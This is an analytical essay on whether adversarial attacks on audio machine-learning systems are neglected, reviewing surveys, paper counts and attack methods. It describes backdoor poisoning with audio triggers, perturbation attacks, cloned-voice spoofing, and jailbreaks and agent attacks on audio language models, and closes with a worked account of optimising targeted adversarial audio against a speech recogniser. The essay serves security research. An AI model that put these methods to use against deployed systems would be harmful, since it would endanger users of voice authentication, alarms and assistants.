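# Is Adversarial Risk Neglected in End-to-End Audio Systems?

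## The claim that audio security is neglected, and how to test it

Machine-learning systems now process sound to transcribe speech, verify callers' identities, detect alarms and breaking glass, remove noise from calls and answer spoken questions. Attackers can mislead all of these systems. They may add a faint signal to a recording to cause an error, play back or synthesise someone else's voice, or tamper with the training recordings. The risk from such attacks is called adversarial risk, and some researchers have complained for years that their field neglects it.

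An early claim of neglect concerned only speech paralinguistics, which deals with how somebody speaks, or who is speaking, rather than with the words. Its tasks include judging emotion, spotting deception, looking for signs of illness and verifying identity. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, which had circulated since 2017, Gong and Poellabauer (2018) wrote that the threat of adversarial attacks had "not yet found widespread attention" among researchers in this area. They said that, to their knowledge, every earlier attack on speech had targeted speech recognition, which turns speech into text. They also cited an earlier attack on music, so they knew that other people were attacking audio systems, and their point was that the paralinguistics community had not yet looked at its own. They then attacked three paralinguistic tasks.

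*SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2019) called research on audio attacks "still limited" compared with the large body of work on images, and added that there were few published defences. It attributed the shortage of attacks to the difficulty of building them. Sound unfolds over time, which complicates the systems that process it, and one second of audio at a common sampling rate holds 16,000 numbers, whereas the standard test images of the day had about a thousand pixels or fewer. A shortage caused by difficulty is not quite the same as neglect. A year later, *Adversarial attacks on audio source separation* (Takahashi, Inoue and Mitsufuji, 2020) said that researchers had "largely neglected" the robustness of systems that split a mixed recording into its separate voices and instruments.

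All of this is history and cannot show how things stand today, but papers from 2025 and 2026 still make the same complaint about narrower parts of the field. Su, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* that the security of sound event detection "remains underexplored". In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) also use "underexplored" to describe attacks that alter only the audio input to models that process video, sound and text together. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *STEP* that defences against poisoned training data are "still in their infancy" for audio.

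Such a phrase is weak evidence by itself, because anyone with a new attack to publish has a reason to call the area underexplored, and a determined reader could probably find the phrase in papers from any year. The concessions in the same papers deserve more weight, since they make the authors' own contribution look smaller. Su and colleagues describe attacks on speech tasks as "well documented". In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) say that researchers have "extensively studied" attacks on speech recognition and speaker recognition, and find only "limited" work on models that output audio. If they are right, the general claim of neglect is already out of date for speech recognition and for speaker recognition, one of the paralinguistic tasks that Gong and Poellabauer had in mind.

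### What makes a system end-to-end

*End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) describes older speech recognisers as systems built from several components. One component extracted acoustic features from the signal, an acoustic model related those features to speech sounds, a language model scored likely sequences of words, and a search procedure combined the scores into a transcript. Engineers supplied other parts, such as a pronunciation dictionary. An end-to-end system replaces these components with one trained network that maps sound, or a light transform of it, directly to an output.

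The term "end-to-end" is used loosely. Prabhavalkar and colleagues discuss eight senses of it, including training every part jointly towards a single objective and doing without outside knowledge such as a dictionary, then settle on a definition that combines several. Security papers use the term even more loosely. The recogniser that Du and colleagues present as a typical end-to-end system trims silences and computes a standard set of spectral features before the network runs.

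An attacker only needs the system to be end-to-end in the loose sense. The usual attack needs the gradient, which gives, for each number in the recording, the direction in which a small change would increase the model's error. In a single network the attacker can compute the gradient from the output back to the sound wave, and a fixed transform at the front is only a small obstacle. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) rebuilt the transform in a differentiable form so that the gradient could pass through it.

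Voice assistants are now moving from separate components to a single model, as speech recognition did earlier. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that companies had built their voice agents from separate products for transcription, reasoning and speech synthesis, and that OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 offered one model in their place. OpenAI had pitched an earlier version the same way, saying in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says New Speech-to-Speech Model Designed for Customer Support* that a single model reduces delay and preserves nuance. The pitch leaves out a security difference. A chain of products produces a transcript in the middle, which a company can log and screen, while a model that goes directly from sound to sound need not produce one. The chain is hardly safe either, since its transcription stage may well be an end-to-end network itself.

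Audio systems perform many different tasks. *Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2* (2024), a benchmark for spoken language models, has 180 tasks, which it first divides into two groups, one for speech and one for music and other audio. The security literature focuses on a handful of tasks, including speech recognition and speaker verification. Speech recognition produces a transcript or, on a smart speaker, a command. Speaker verification decides whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be, and it is called voice authentication when a bank or a lock uses the result to grant access. Gong and Poellabauer illustrate the danger with a burglar who gets past a voice-operated lock.

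Sound event detection outputs a list of sounds with their start and end times. In Su and colleagues' burglary scenario, the attacker would want the system to omit the forced door and the broken glass. Noise suppression outputs audio, ideally the speech without the background. Video-conferencing software already uses it, and Schwarzer and colleagues point to research on it for emergency radio and air-traffic control, where an attacker would be satisfied with making the speech unintelligible. An audio language model takes in sound and answers in text or speech, so an attacker's possible goals are as open-ended as users' requests.

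### How an attacker goes about it

Attackers can target an audio system in three quite different ways. The most studied in this literature is altering the input, where the attacker changes the recording but not the model. The result is an adversarial example, an input that the model gets wrong even though a human listener notices little or no change. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this kind of attack evasion in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

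An attacker can also corrupt the training data, which NIST calls poisoning. Wang and colleagues worry most about a form of poisoning called a backdoor. The attacker adds recordings that contain a trigger, such as a tone, a shift in pitch or the echo of a particular room, and labels them all with one chosen answer. These recordings make up a small fraction of the training set. The finished model behaves normally on ordinary sound but gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. Companies that outsource training or buy a model from someone else have little chance of seeing the data being poisoned.

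The remaining way is to imitate a voice. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used a commercial tool to clone 40 speakers from about four minutes of recordings each, then played the clones and real voices to 50 listeners. The clones could sound as real as the humans. But the listeners judged only whether a voice sounded human, which is an easier test than convincing a bank that the voice belongs to a particular customer. Still, a cloned voice need not contain any perturbation. The verification model may find a match, as its designers intended, and the system can still be fooled because it wrongly treats the sound as coming from a live person. The natural defence is therefore a countermeasure, a detector that tries to tell live speech from replayed or synthetic speech. A model hardened against perturbations may be no better at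 this. Not everyone separates cloning from perturbation attacks in this way, and NIST classifies deepfakes used against face recognition as evasion.

For altered inputs the attacker's problem has a compact form. Write $x$ for the recording (a long list of numbers), $f$ for the model and $\eta$ for the perturbation, the small signal that the attacker adds. Gong and Poellabauer put it this way:

$$\text{minimise } \|\eta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\eta) \neq f(x)$$

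That is, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the output. The bars stand for some measure of size, often the largest change to any single number. This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong output will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular output $t$, and the condition becomes $f(x+\eta)=t$. Many attacks instead limit the size of the perturbation and look for the most damage within that limit.

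The problem is usually too hard to solve exactly because a deep network is such an irregular function. The fast gradient sign method, which Gong and Poellabauer use, approximates a solution by moving every number in the recording by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down as the gradient indicates. They argue that such small changes can be enough because their effects add up. If a neuron receives all $n$ numbers of the recording, with weights of average magnitude $m$, and every change has the same sign as its weight, the neuron's input shifts by $\epsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows with the length of the recording, even though $\epsilon$ stays the same.

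Gong and Poellabauer treat the large number of values in a recording as an advantage for the attacker, but Du and colleagues held that the high sampling rate makes audio harder to attack than images, because slight noise is less likely to disturb local features. The argument that many small changes add up is sound for the neuron it describes, but it assumes that the average weight does not shrink as the input grows, and real networks rarely feed a whole recording to one neuron. The network that Gong and Poellabauer discuss first cuts the sound into 40-millisecond frames. The argument makes small perturbations plausible, but experiments are needed to measure how small they can be.

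Audio researchers usually report the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{perturbation}}}$$

Here $P$ is power, which is proportional to the square of amplitude. A perturbation at 1% of the signal's amplitude has one ten-thousandth of its power, so the ratio is ten times the base-10 logarithm of 10,000, or 40 dB. At 10% of the amplitude, the ratio is 20 dB. A higher ratio means a quieter perturbation. When Su and colleagues compared four attacks on two sound event detectors, the ratios ran from about 7 to 20 dB. The perturbations were therefore not faint, ranging from roughly 43% down to 10% of the signal's amplitude.

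The signal-to-noise ratio also doesn't track human hearing very well. For *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers rate 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips. The rank correlation between the ratio and the ratings was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One reason is that a loud sound masks a quieter one near it in time and pitch, so the same perturbation may be obvious in one passage and inaudible in another. The correlation probably understates the ratio's usefulness a little, because some of the alterations changed speed or pitch. The ratio compares clips sample by sample, so such changes lower it even when the result sounds natural. Even so, a high ratio in a paper doesn't prove that people would fail to notice the perturbation.

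Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. It matters a good deal whether those outputs include confidence scores, as Du and colleagues assume, or only the final answer. NIST regards black-box attacks as more practical and white-box attacks mainly as a test of the worst case. That view is fair for a model behind a company's interface, but less so for open models, whose weights anybody can download. Schwarzer and colleagues base their argument on this availability. An attacker without access may also build the attack on a different model and hope it transfers, meaning that it works on the target model too.

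Getting the altered recording to the model is a further difficulty for an attacker. Many experiments feed it in as a file. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the recording and a microphone picks it up, so the room, the distance and the equipment all distort the perturbation. Some papers simulate this step. Schwarzer and colleagues apply the measured echo of a room to the sound, which makes the attack harder than one on a file but easier than one on a device in someone's home.

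Most papers report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack gets the intended output, and this number depends heavily on what counts as a success and which attempts are included. Bhattacharya and colleagues attacked a model that recognises 35 spoken words. Their attack succeeded 97% of the time when any wrong word would do (an untargeted attack) and 78% of the time when it had to produce a chosen one. Hussain and colleagues count only the cases that the model got right before the attack. Bhattacharya and colleagues define the untargeted rate as the share of altered clips that the model misclassifies, and one of their models, which classifies urban scenes, is right on only 77% of clean clips. Read literally, that definition would give an attack that changed nothing a success rate of about 23%.

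### Four yardsticks for adequate attention

"Too little attention" has no meaning until somebody says how much would be enough. There are at least four ways to measure it.

The most obvious measure of neglect is how much research exists compared with work on images or with the field as a whole. NIST puts the literature on adversarial machine learning at more than 11,354 papers between 2021 and July 2024, so audio could have a small share of it and still have a great many papers. But a high count can include a lot of repetition. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, points out that every newly released model gives attackers a new target and hence a new paper, whether or not anybody learns much from it. A low count may reflect indifference or merely a hard problem, as the explanation that Du and colleagues gave in 2019 shows.

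The balance of attack and defence papers is a better guide than their volume to whether this research makes anyone safer. Volume can rise while the balance gets worse, if most of the new papers are attacks. Zhang finds more attack papers than defence papers in AI security generally and thinks incentives are to blame, but does not claim that the two should be equal. An attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, whereas a defence has to hold across models and data, and against adaptive attacks, whose designers know the defence and work around it. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret, because one defence that met this standard would be worth more than many attacks, and a field with many weak defences would look healthy by this measure.

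Another measure is coverage, the share of audio tasks that anybody has tested for security. Research on speech recognition helps protect a glass-break detector only if its lessons carry over, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. *MAEB* (2026), a benchmark of 30 audio tasks drawn from a collection of 98, evaluated more than 50 models and found that those trained on speech do poorly on environmental sound, and vice versa. That result concerns accuracy, not security, but it suggests that the models learn rather different things. Hussain and colleagues found that their attacks transferred between models only to a limited extent. One weakness of coverage is that it weights every task equally, so an untested music-genre classifier would lower the score as much as an untested system for air-traffic radio, even though few people would worry about the first.

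The last yardstick is whether the companies that run these systems have tested and protected them in proportion to the harm a wrong output could do. Market size is a poor measure of that harm. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of 19 billion dollars for the speech and voice recognition market in 2025, which indicates how far the technology has spread but not how much one fraudulent bank transfer would cost. The public record is also poorest on what companies have done to protect their products. Zhang notes that companies have good reason to protect their models and little reason to describe how, so the literature could contain many attacks and few defences even if the deployed systems were reasonably secure. It could also contain many defences that no company has ever installed.

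Whether audio security is neglected therefore depends on the yardstick. Speech recognition could easily pass on volume and fail on balance. Sound event detection might fail on volume and coverage, but how much that mattered would depend on how many alarms relied on it. The fourth yardstick is the one that matters to people who use these systems, but outsiders have the least evidence about it.

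## What surveys and counts of papers show

The bibliographies of surveys can serve as a rough census of a research field, because anyone who writes a survey has to decide which papers belong to the field. Zhang used them to compare the amount of research on attacks and defences. The main sample was 16 systematization papers, which are surveys that security conferences publish to organize a fairly mature topic. Zhang sorted the works they cited by main contribution. A paper counted as an attack if it found, improved or evaluated a way to exploit a model, and as a defence if it prevented, detected or limited such exploitation, or proved it impossible. Zhang excluded surveys, benchmarks, datasets and papers without a clear leaning. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

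The ratio of attacks to defences depends heavily on which surveys are in the sample. One of the 16 covers certified robustness, meaning mathematical guarantees that no perturbation below a given size can change a model's answer, and it cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. Another covers black-box attacks and cites 172 attacks and 5 defences. If a work counts once for every survey that cites it, Zhang's table adds up to 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of 1.40. The ratio would be 1.92 without the survey of certified robustness and 1.10 without the survey of black-box attacks. Single surveys affect the median less, and it is about 1.8 attacks for each defence. Twelve of the 16 surveys in the table cite more attacks than defences, although Zhang gives the number as eleven in the text.

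Zhang also tallied a second, looser group of surveys and found an average of 2.15 attacks per defence. This is an average of 15 separate ratios, so a survey with very few defences can strongly affect it. Pooling the same 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 attacks per defence. AI security as a whole seems to have between one and two attack papers for each defence paper.

### Is speech more lopsided than vision?

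One of the 16 systematization papers, *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), is about speech. It reviews attacks on speech and speaker recognition, and appeared at a leading security conference in 2021. Zhang counts 39 attacks and 20 defences in its bibliography. The second group includes a survey, *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies of Speaker Recognition Systems* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), with 29 attacks and 16 defences. Both ratios are close to the median, so by this measure speech is a fairly ordinary part of AI security.

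Zhang's tables also include surveys of attacks on image systems, three of which have figures for both sides.

| Subject of the survey | Year | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and speaker recognition | 2021 | 39 | 20 | 1.95 |
| Speaker recognition | 2022 | 29 | 16 | 1.81 |
| Object recognition in images | 2020 | 27 | 45 | 0.60 |
| Physical attacks on camera surveillance | 2023 | 25 | 7 | 3.57 |
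| Visual attacks in the physical world | 2026 | 56 | 31 | 1.81 |

Speech falls well inside the range for images. Pooling the rows would make speech look worse, at 1.89 against 1.30 for images, but only because of the survey of object recognition, without which the image figure rises to 2.13. Five surveys are far too few to rank the two fields, and they differ in scope as much as in subject. Still, Zhang's figures for conferences also count against the idea that speech is unusually short of defences. Among the works that the 16 systematization papers cite, those from the three main computer vision conferences include between 4.6 and 17 attacks for each defence. Zhang doesn't discuss speech conferences, but their ratio is unlikely to be much higher.

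The count of 39 attacks to 20 defences also covers more than speech. For the systematization papers, Zhang labelled whole bibliographies, whatever system each cited paper was about. Abdullah and colleagues cite nine defences from computer vision to argue that these would not solve the problem for speech, so Zhang's 20 defences probably include several that were not designed for audio. The attack count must have the same fault, since the paper also cites the classic attacks on images.

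Research on cloned voices creates a bigger uncertainty. Zhang's table lists a 2025 survey of speech deepfake detection with 46 defences and no attack count, so it has no ratio and isn't included in the average. Adding its 46 defences to the two speech surveys would give 68 attacks and 82 defences. That total would also be misleading, because people who build voice synthesisers publish their work as speech technology rather than as attacks, so the count would include the detectors but miss most of the synthesisers. The comparison is fairer for adversarial perturbations, since hardly anyone builds one except to fool or test a model.

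### What the attack tables record

A count of papers treats an attack on a file the same as an attack on a smart speaker across a room. Abdullah and colleagues recorded the difference. Their main table lists 18 attacks and shows how the sound reached the model in each case. Researchers had tested eight of the attacks over the air and one through a telephone network, and the remaining nine only as files. (The text also credits one of those nine, by Qin and colleagues, with working over the air, which the table does not.)

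The eight attacks over the air are of four kinds. One shone a modulated laser at the microphone, which responded as if to sound, and another used ultrasound. Three played commands so distorted that people heard only noise. The other three hid a command in audio that still sounded clean to listeners, as an adversarial example in the strict sense must. Of the 18 attacks in the table, 12 are of this last kind, and only three of those 12 were played over the air, at distances of two metres or less. For two of the three, the table also gives the time needed to prepare the audio, 4.6 hours and 18 hours.

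Nine of the attacks in the table assumed full access to the model, and researchers had tried only two of those over the air, compared with six of the seven black-box attacks. Abdullah and colleagues don't point out this difference. It may arise because somebody who attacks an open model on a computer can feed it a file, whereas somebody who attacks a commercial smart speaker usually has to play it a sound. But it means that much of the early research combined the most generous assumption about the attacker's knowledge with the easiest way of delivering the sound. The table also lists a preparation time for only five of the 18 attacks, ranging from seconds to 32 hours, and the number of queries to the model for only five.

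Other surveys from the same period show a similar pattern. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) covers only speech recognition but includes a wider range of attacks. It lists 46 attacks and classes 23 as physical, meaning that the signal travelled to a microphone. Eleven of those 23 exploit the microphone's hardware with ultrasound, laser light or electromagnetic waves. Excluding these 11, 12 of the remaining 35 attacks are physical, or about a third. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reviews nine attacks on speaker recognition, four over the air and one by telephone.

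These tables overlap, and the telephone attack that Lan and colleagues list also appears in Abdullah and colleagues' table, so the numbers can't simply be added. They show that by about 2021 researchers had tested between a third and a little over half of the known attacks outside the computer. The complaint that audio attacks exist only as files was therefore about half right at the time. The tables don't show how well such attacks work outside the computer or whether they transfer to another model. Abdullah and colleagues and Chen and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about transfer.

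The tables of defences agree much less. Abdullah and colleagues list five, four of which try to establish whether a live person is speaking. Chen and colleagues list 30 for speech recognition alone. They had slightly more time, but most of the gap comes from selection. Abdullah and colleagues deliberately covered only a handful of works on detecting live speech, while Chen and colleagues included ten that identify the source of a sound. The ratio of attacks to defences is 3.6 in the tables by Abdullah and colleagues and 1.5 in those by Chen and colleagues. Lan and colleagues complained that the earlier survey paid little attention to defences, and these counts give that complaint some support.

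### Which tasks have a survey

Surveys cover speaker verification particularly closely. For *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) searched five databases for papers since 2010 that combined a term for voice authentication, speaker recognition or anti-spoofing with a term for some kind of attack. A later revision extends the search to March 2026. The search returned 4,957 records, or 4,632 without duplicates. They discarded 2,676 by title, mostly because the papers were about spoofing faces, satellite positioning or network addresses. They read the full text of the remaining 1,956 and kept 86.

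The count of 86 papers understates the research on attacks on voice authentication, because Kamel and colleagues included only studies that proposed or measured an attack and reported numerical results. They left a systematic treatment of defences to others, so a paper on a new countermeasure could easily have passed the title screening and been excluded later. The 1,956 papers that passed the title screening are probably a better guide to the size of the surrounding literature, though that figure is likely too high because titles were the only basis for selection at that stage. Even if most of those papers were marginal, it would be hard to call speaker verification neglected by number of papers.

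Kamel and colleagues see the neglect in how earlier surveys divided the subject. They compare six of these surveys against four kinds of attack: poisoned training data, perturbations, cloned voices and what they call adversarial spoofing, in which the attacker adds a perturbation to a cloned voice to get past both the speaker model and its countermeasure. One survey covers only poisoning, two cover only perturbations and three cover only cloned voices. None gives substantial space to adversarial spoofing. The comparison slightly understates what Lan and colleagues cover, since they do review an attempt to harden countermeasures against perturbations. But the general point is sound, because attackers can combine methods that the surveys treat separately. A bank that read only about perturbations would learn little about attacks that add them to a cloned voice.

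Speech recognition has several surveys too. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) reviews attacks and defences, focusing on rescue, military and emergency services. *Backdoor Attacks against Voice Recognition Systems* (2024) covers backdoors in speech and speaker recognition.

More recent surveys follow the move to larger models. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce content its safety rules forbid) as well as perturbations and backdoors. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, October 2026) surveys agents built on audio language models that run at least partly on devices in homes, cars and robots. It follows the sound from the microphone through the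 agent's memory and reasoning to the tools the agent operates. One of the eight earlier surveys it uses for comparison, by Rahimov and colleagues, already dealt with the safety of audio agents.

| Survey | Systems covered | Main kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and colleagues | Speech and speaker recognition | Altered inputs |
| Chen and colleagues | Speech recognition | Altered inputs, attacks on microphones |
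| Huynh and colleagues | Speech recognition in critical services | Altered inputs |
| Lan and colleagues | Speaker recognition | Altered inputs |
| Tan and colleagues | Speaker recognition | Altered inputs |
| *Backdoor Attacks against Voice Recognition Systems* | Speech and speaker recognition | Backdoors |
| Kamel and colleagues | Voice authentication | Poisoning, perturbations, cloned voices, adversarial spoofing |
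| Wen and colleagues | Models for audio and video | Perturbations, backdoors, jailbreaks |
| Wang, Kang and colleagues | Audio agents on local devices | Attacks at each stage from microphone to action |

Speech dominates the nine surveys, and none is about emotion recognition, sound event detection, noise suppression or music. Such a survey may exist, but their authors compare their work with earlier reviews to show what is missing, and the reviews they name don't cover those tasks either. Wang, Kang and colleagues do define audio to include sounds other than speech, and they list security beyond speech as an open problem.

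The broader surveys don't fill the gap. Wen and colleagues summarise 25 perturbation attacks in a table, with the task for each. Sixteen are on speech recognition, two on speaker recognition, two on speech classification and one on wake-word detection in a voice assistant. The other four involve video or a chat model. None is labelled as an attack on emotion recognition, environmental sound or noise removal.

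A missing survey is only indirect evidence of a thin literature, because surveyors need a few dozen papers to work with and will come late to a subject that has ten. Still, audio agents are a recent product and already have at least two surveys, while emotion recognition has none, even though Gong and Poellabauer attacked it in 2018. Surveyors seem to favor new products. The existing surveys give no reason to think that the original complaint of neglect is out of date for emotion recognition.

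### Audio beside images and text

People who call audio neglected are usually comparing it with images, so counts of papers on each would help. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there had been "much fewer studies" of audio, but they gave no figure. They attributed the gap to the complexity of audio signals and speech recognisers, as Du and colleagues had in *SirenAttack* two years earlier.

Zhang's count doesn't supply the figure either, because it sorts papers into attacks and defences, not by type of data. In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) built a dataset of attacks in many fields from the academic literature, to support a method for assessing the risk of attacks on a particular machine-learning system. But they compiled it to estimate how often attacks succeed, so it may not reflect the amount of research in each field.

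Some anecdotal evidence points to a gap. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) searched the literature using terms for text, vision, audio and video, but still needed extra queries on audio attacks to ensure it covered what it calls "less-represented modalities". This is limited evidence, but it is stronger than the usual complaint of neglect because it describes what happened during a search and doesn't promote an audio paper.

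*Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) contains the same complaint about text that others were making about audio, that researchers had explored attacks on images much more. Research on adversarial examples began with images, so in those years every other kind of data was behind. A gap between audio and images is therefore weak evidence that researchers neglected audio in particular. A gap between audio and text would be more informative, since both started behind.

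The comparison is also becoming harder. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) surveys text, images, video and audio together, on the grounds that a model that accepts all four inherits the weaknesses of each. A paper on such a model may test only images even though people can also talk to the system, so whether to count it as audio research is largely subjective.

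### Would more defence papers help?

Zhang considers the objection that a surplus of attack papers may not be a problem, because researchers have to learn how systems fail before they can protect them, and a defence built too early may guard against the wrong threat. Zhang replies that in several areas, including adversarial examples, researchers have already spent years working out the threats. If the surplus belonged only to an early stage, it should have shrunk as the field grew, but in Zhang's sample attacks pulled ahead of defences around 2016 and the largest yearly gap came in 2021. The gap narrows after 2022, which Zhang attributes to the delay before surveys include new papers.

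For audio I think the objection is right about some threats and wrong about others, if one goes by the surveys.

In 2020 Abdullah and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack on speech systems and no attack that extracted private information from them. Four years later there were enough backdoor attacks for a survey of their own. Researchers were still discovering whole classes of threat in 2020, so it would have been odd to expect finished defences against them. Judging by the surveys, researchers have covered little of sound event detection and noise suppression, so the same applies there today. But Wen and colleagues' table already lists 16 perturbation attacks on speech recognisers, and a seventeenth would add much less than a defence that works. Zhang takes a similar position on AI security in general, but accepts that some subfields may still need mostly attack research.

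Another objection is that defences are missing from products rather than from papers. Researchers may have proposed plenty of defences that companies don't use because they slow a system down, make it less accurate or require new hardware. Abdullah and colleagues point out, for example, that some defences for home assistants need extra sensors, which manufacturers with thin profit margins are unlikely to pay for. They also warn that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on perturbed recordings, can make the model less accurate on ordinary speech, which users would notice at once.

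Zhang accepts that this may be the real obstacle in some areas, and widens the proposal to include engineering, maintenance and better ways for companies to share what they learn. But Zhang also argues that other people can't examine or build on defences that exist only inside companies. That is a good reason to want public research on defences, although it doesn't make the number of papers a good measure of safety. A company could protect its product well with one old method, or leave it exposed even though many new ones have been published.

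### What the counts leave out

Surveyors choose which papers to cite, and a survey's topic often determines the balance between attacks and defences. A survey of black-box attacks, for example, will mostly cite attacks. Zhang acknowledges that the figures may reflect how surveyors present a field rather than how much research it produces. Zhang also does not report how closely different people would agree on the labels, which matters for papers that present both an attack and a remedy. The two speech surveys in the sample date from 2021 and 2022, so their ratios don't cover audio language models.

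Survey writers, like people presenting a new attack, have a reason to find a gap. In 2022 Lan and colleagues wrote that the literature lacked a thorough review of attacks and defences in speaker recognition. In July of that year Tan and colleagues wrote that there was no systematic review of the subject. Both groups then published one. *Backdoor Attacks against Voice Recognition Systems* opens with nearly the same complaint about backdoors. These statements may all have been true when work on the surveys began, but a shortage of surveys does not show the shortage of research that a charge of neglect requires.

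The most serious omission is that none of the counts weight attacks by exposure. An attack on a widely used payment system counts the same as an attack on a model that nobody has deployed. Even the survey by Huynh and colleagues, which is about critical services, has this problem. They note that, apart from medical speech, organisations don't release recordings from specialised fields such as banking and the military, so developers often train models for those fields on general speech. Outside researchers who want to test such systems face the same lack of data.

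Shapira and colleagues provide an example of a weighted assessment. In their method, a system's owner specifies who might attack it, how easily that person could manipulate its inputs, and how much harm a wrong output would do. The method then combines these answers with published success rates to rank the possible attacks by risk. A fair test of neglect in audio would need a similar assessment for each application that also included the number of users and the likely losses. Under that assessment, one untested alarm system in wide use could matter more than many attacks on laboratory speech recognisers.

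## Speech recognition attacked with full access to the model

Most of what researchers know about attacks on audio comes from laboratory speech recognisers whose internals the attacker can read. These white-box experiments are a poor guide to the danger any particular bank or alarm faces, but they are the best available measure of how fragile the networks are, because ignorance of the model cannot explain a failed attack.

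### Why small changes might add up

The theoretical case for fragility is the accumulation argument, which Gong and Poellabauer took over from research on images. Suppose that a neuron reads all $n$ numbers of a recording and that a larger input to it means a larger error. The fast gradient sign method then gives every change of size $\epsilon$ the same sign as its weight $w_i$, so nothing cancels:

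$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w_i) = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

Here $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. If samples range from −1 to 1, with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 0.01$, a one-second perturbation at 16,000 samples per second shifts the neuron's input by 0.16. A thirty-second perturbation is no louder but shifts the input by 4.8, enough to move a neuron with an S-shaped response from one end of its range to the other.

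Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights all have similar magnitudes, the typical shift is about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.0013 for one second of audio, which is less than a hundredth of the shift an attacker can produce.

The formula overstates the attacker's effect, because weights tend to be smaller when a neuron has more inputs, and real networks process sound in short frames. A standard initialization scales the weights as $1/\sqrt{n}$ to keep the response to ordinary input about the same size. The shift then grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, so going from one second to thirty multiplies it by about 5.5, giving 0.88 instead of 4.8. A neuron that reads a single frame of 40 milliseconds, or 640 samples, shifts by 0.0064 however long the recording is.

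The length of the recording therefore matters much less than the formula implies. But the attacker's advantage over random noise is still about $\sqrt{n}$, whatever the size of the weights. For a frame of 640 samples, this is a factor of about 25, and later layers may compound it.

A recent experiment shows that the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) optimised perturbations against several networks that turn speech into a form other models can use, including HuBERT, a widely used speech encoder. They measured the damage as word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, which can exceed 100% if the model adds enough words. HuBERT's word error rate was 193% with the optimised perturbation, about 10% with random noise of the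 same energy, and about 14% when the same perturbation was shifted in time so that it no longer lined up with the speech.

Zhang and colleagues also compared HuBERT's internal representations of clean and attacked speech at different layers, using a similarity scale where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. The similarity fell from 0.88 at the first layer to 0.08 at the last, as one would expect if small shifts compound with depth. But it was still 0.85 at the last encoder layer of Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI, so the compounding varies a good deal between networks.

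### Aiming at a whole sentence

Most attackers would rather choose the transcript a recogniser produces, since making it misspell a word is of little use to them. Choosing a transcript is harder than choosing a label for a picture, because there are vastly more possible sentences than labels and the model doesn't output a probability for each sentence.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, solved this for DeepSpeech, an end-to-end recogniser of the time. DeepSpeech splits each second of sound into 50 frames. For every frame it gives a probability to each letter, to the space and to a blank symbol. To get text, the system merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "c c blank a a t" and "c a blank t t t" both become "cat". The probability of a phrase is the sum over all the ways of spreading it across the frames, and the loss is the negative logarithm of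 that sum:

$$\text{loss}(x,t) = -\log \sum_{\pi \rightarrow t} \; \prod_{i} p_i(\pi_i \mid x)$$

Each $\pi$ is one way of spreading the phrase $t$ across the frames, and $p_i(\pi_i \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to the symbol $\pi_i$ at frame $i$. Developers already use this loss to train recognisers by adjusting the network. The attacker leaves the network fixed and adjusts the recording instead.

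The attacker then minimises

$$\|\eta\|^2 + c \cdot \text{loss}(x+\eta,\, t)$$

while keeping the peak of the perturbation $\eta$ below some limit. The constant $c$ sets how much the phrase matters relative to quietness. Each step follows the gradient a short way and computes it afresh. Once the recogniser outputs the phrase, the attacker lowers the limit and carries on, and stops when no quieter solution turns up.

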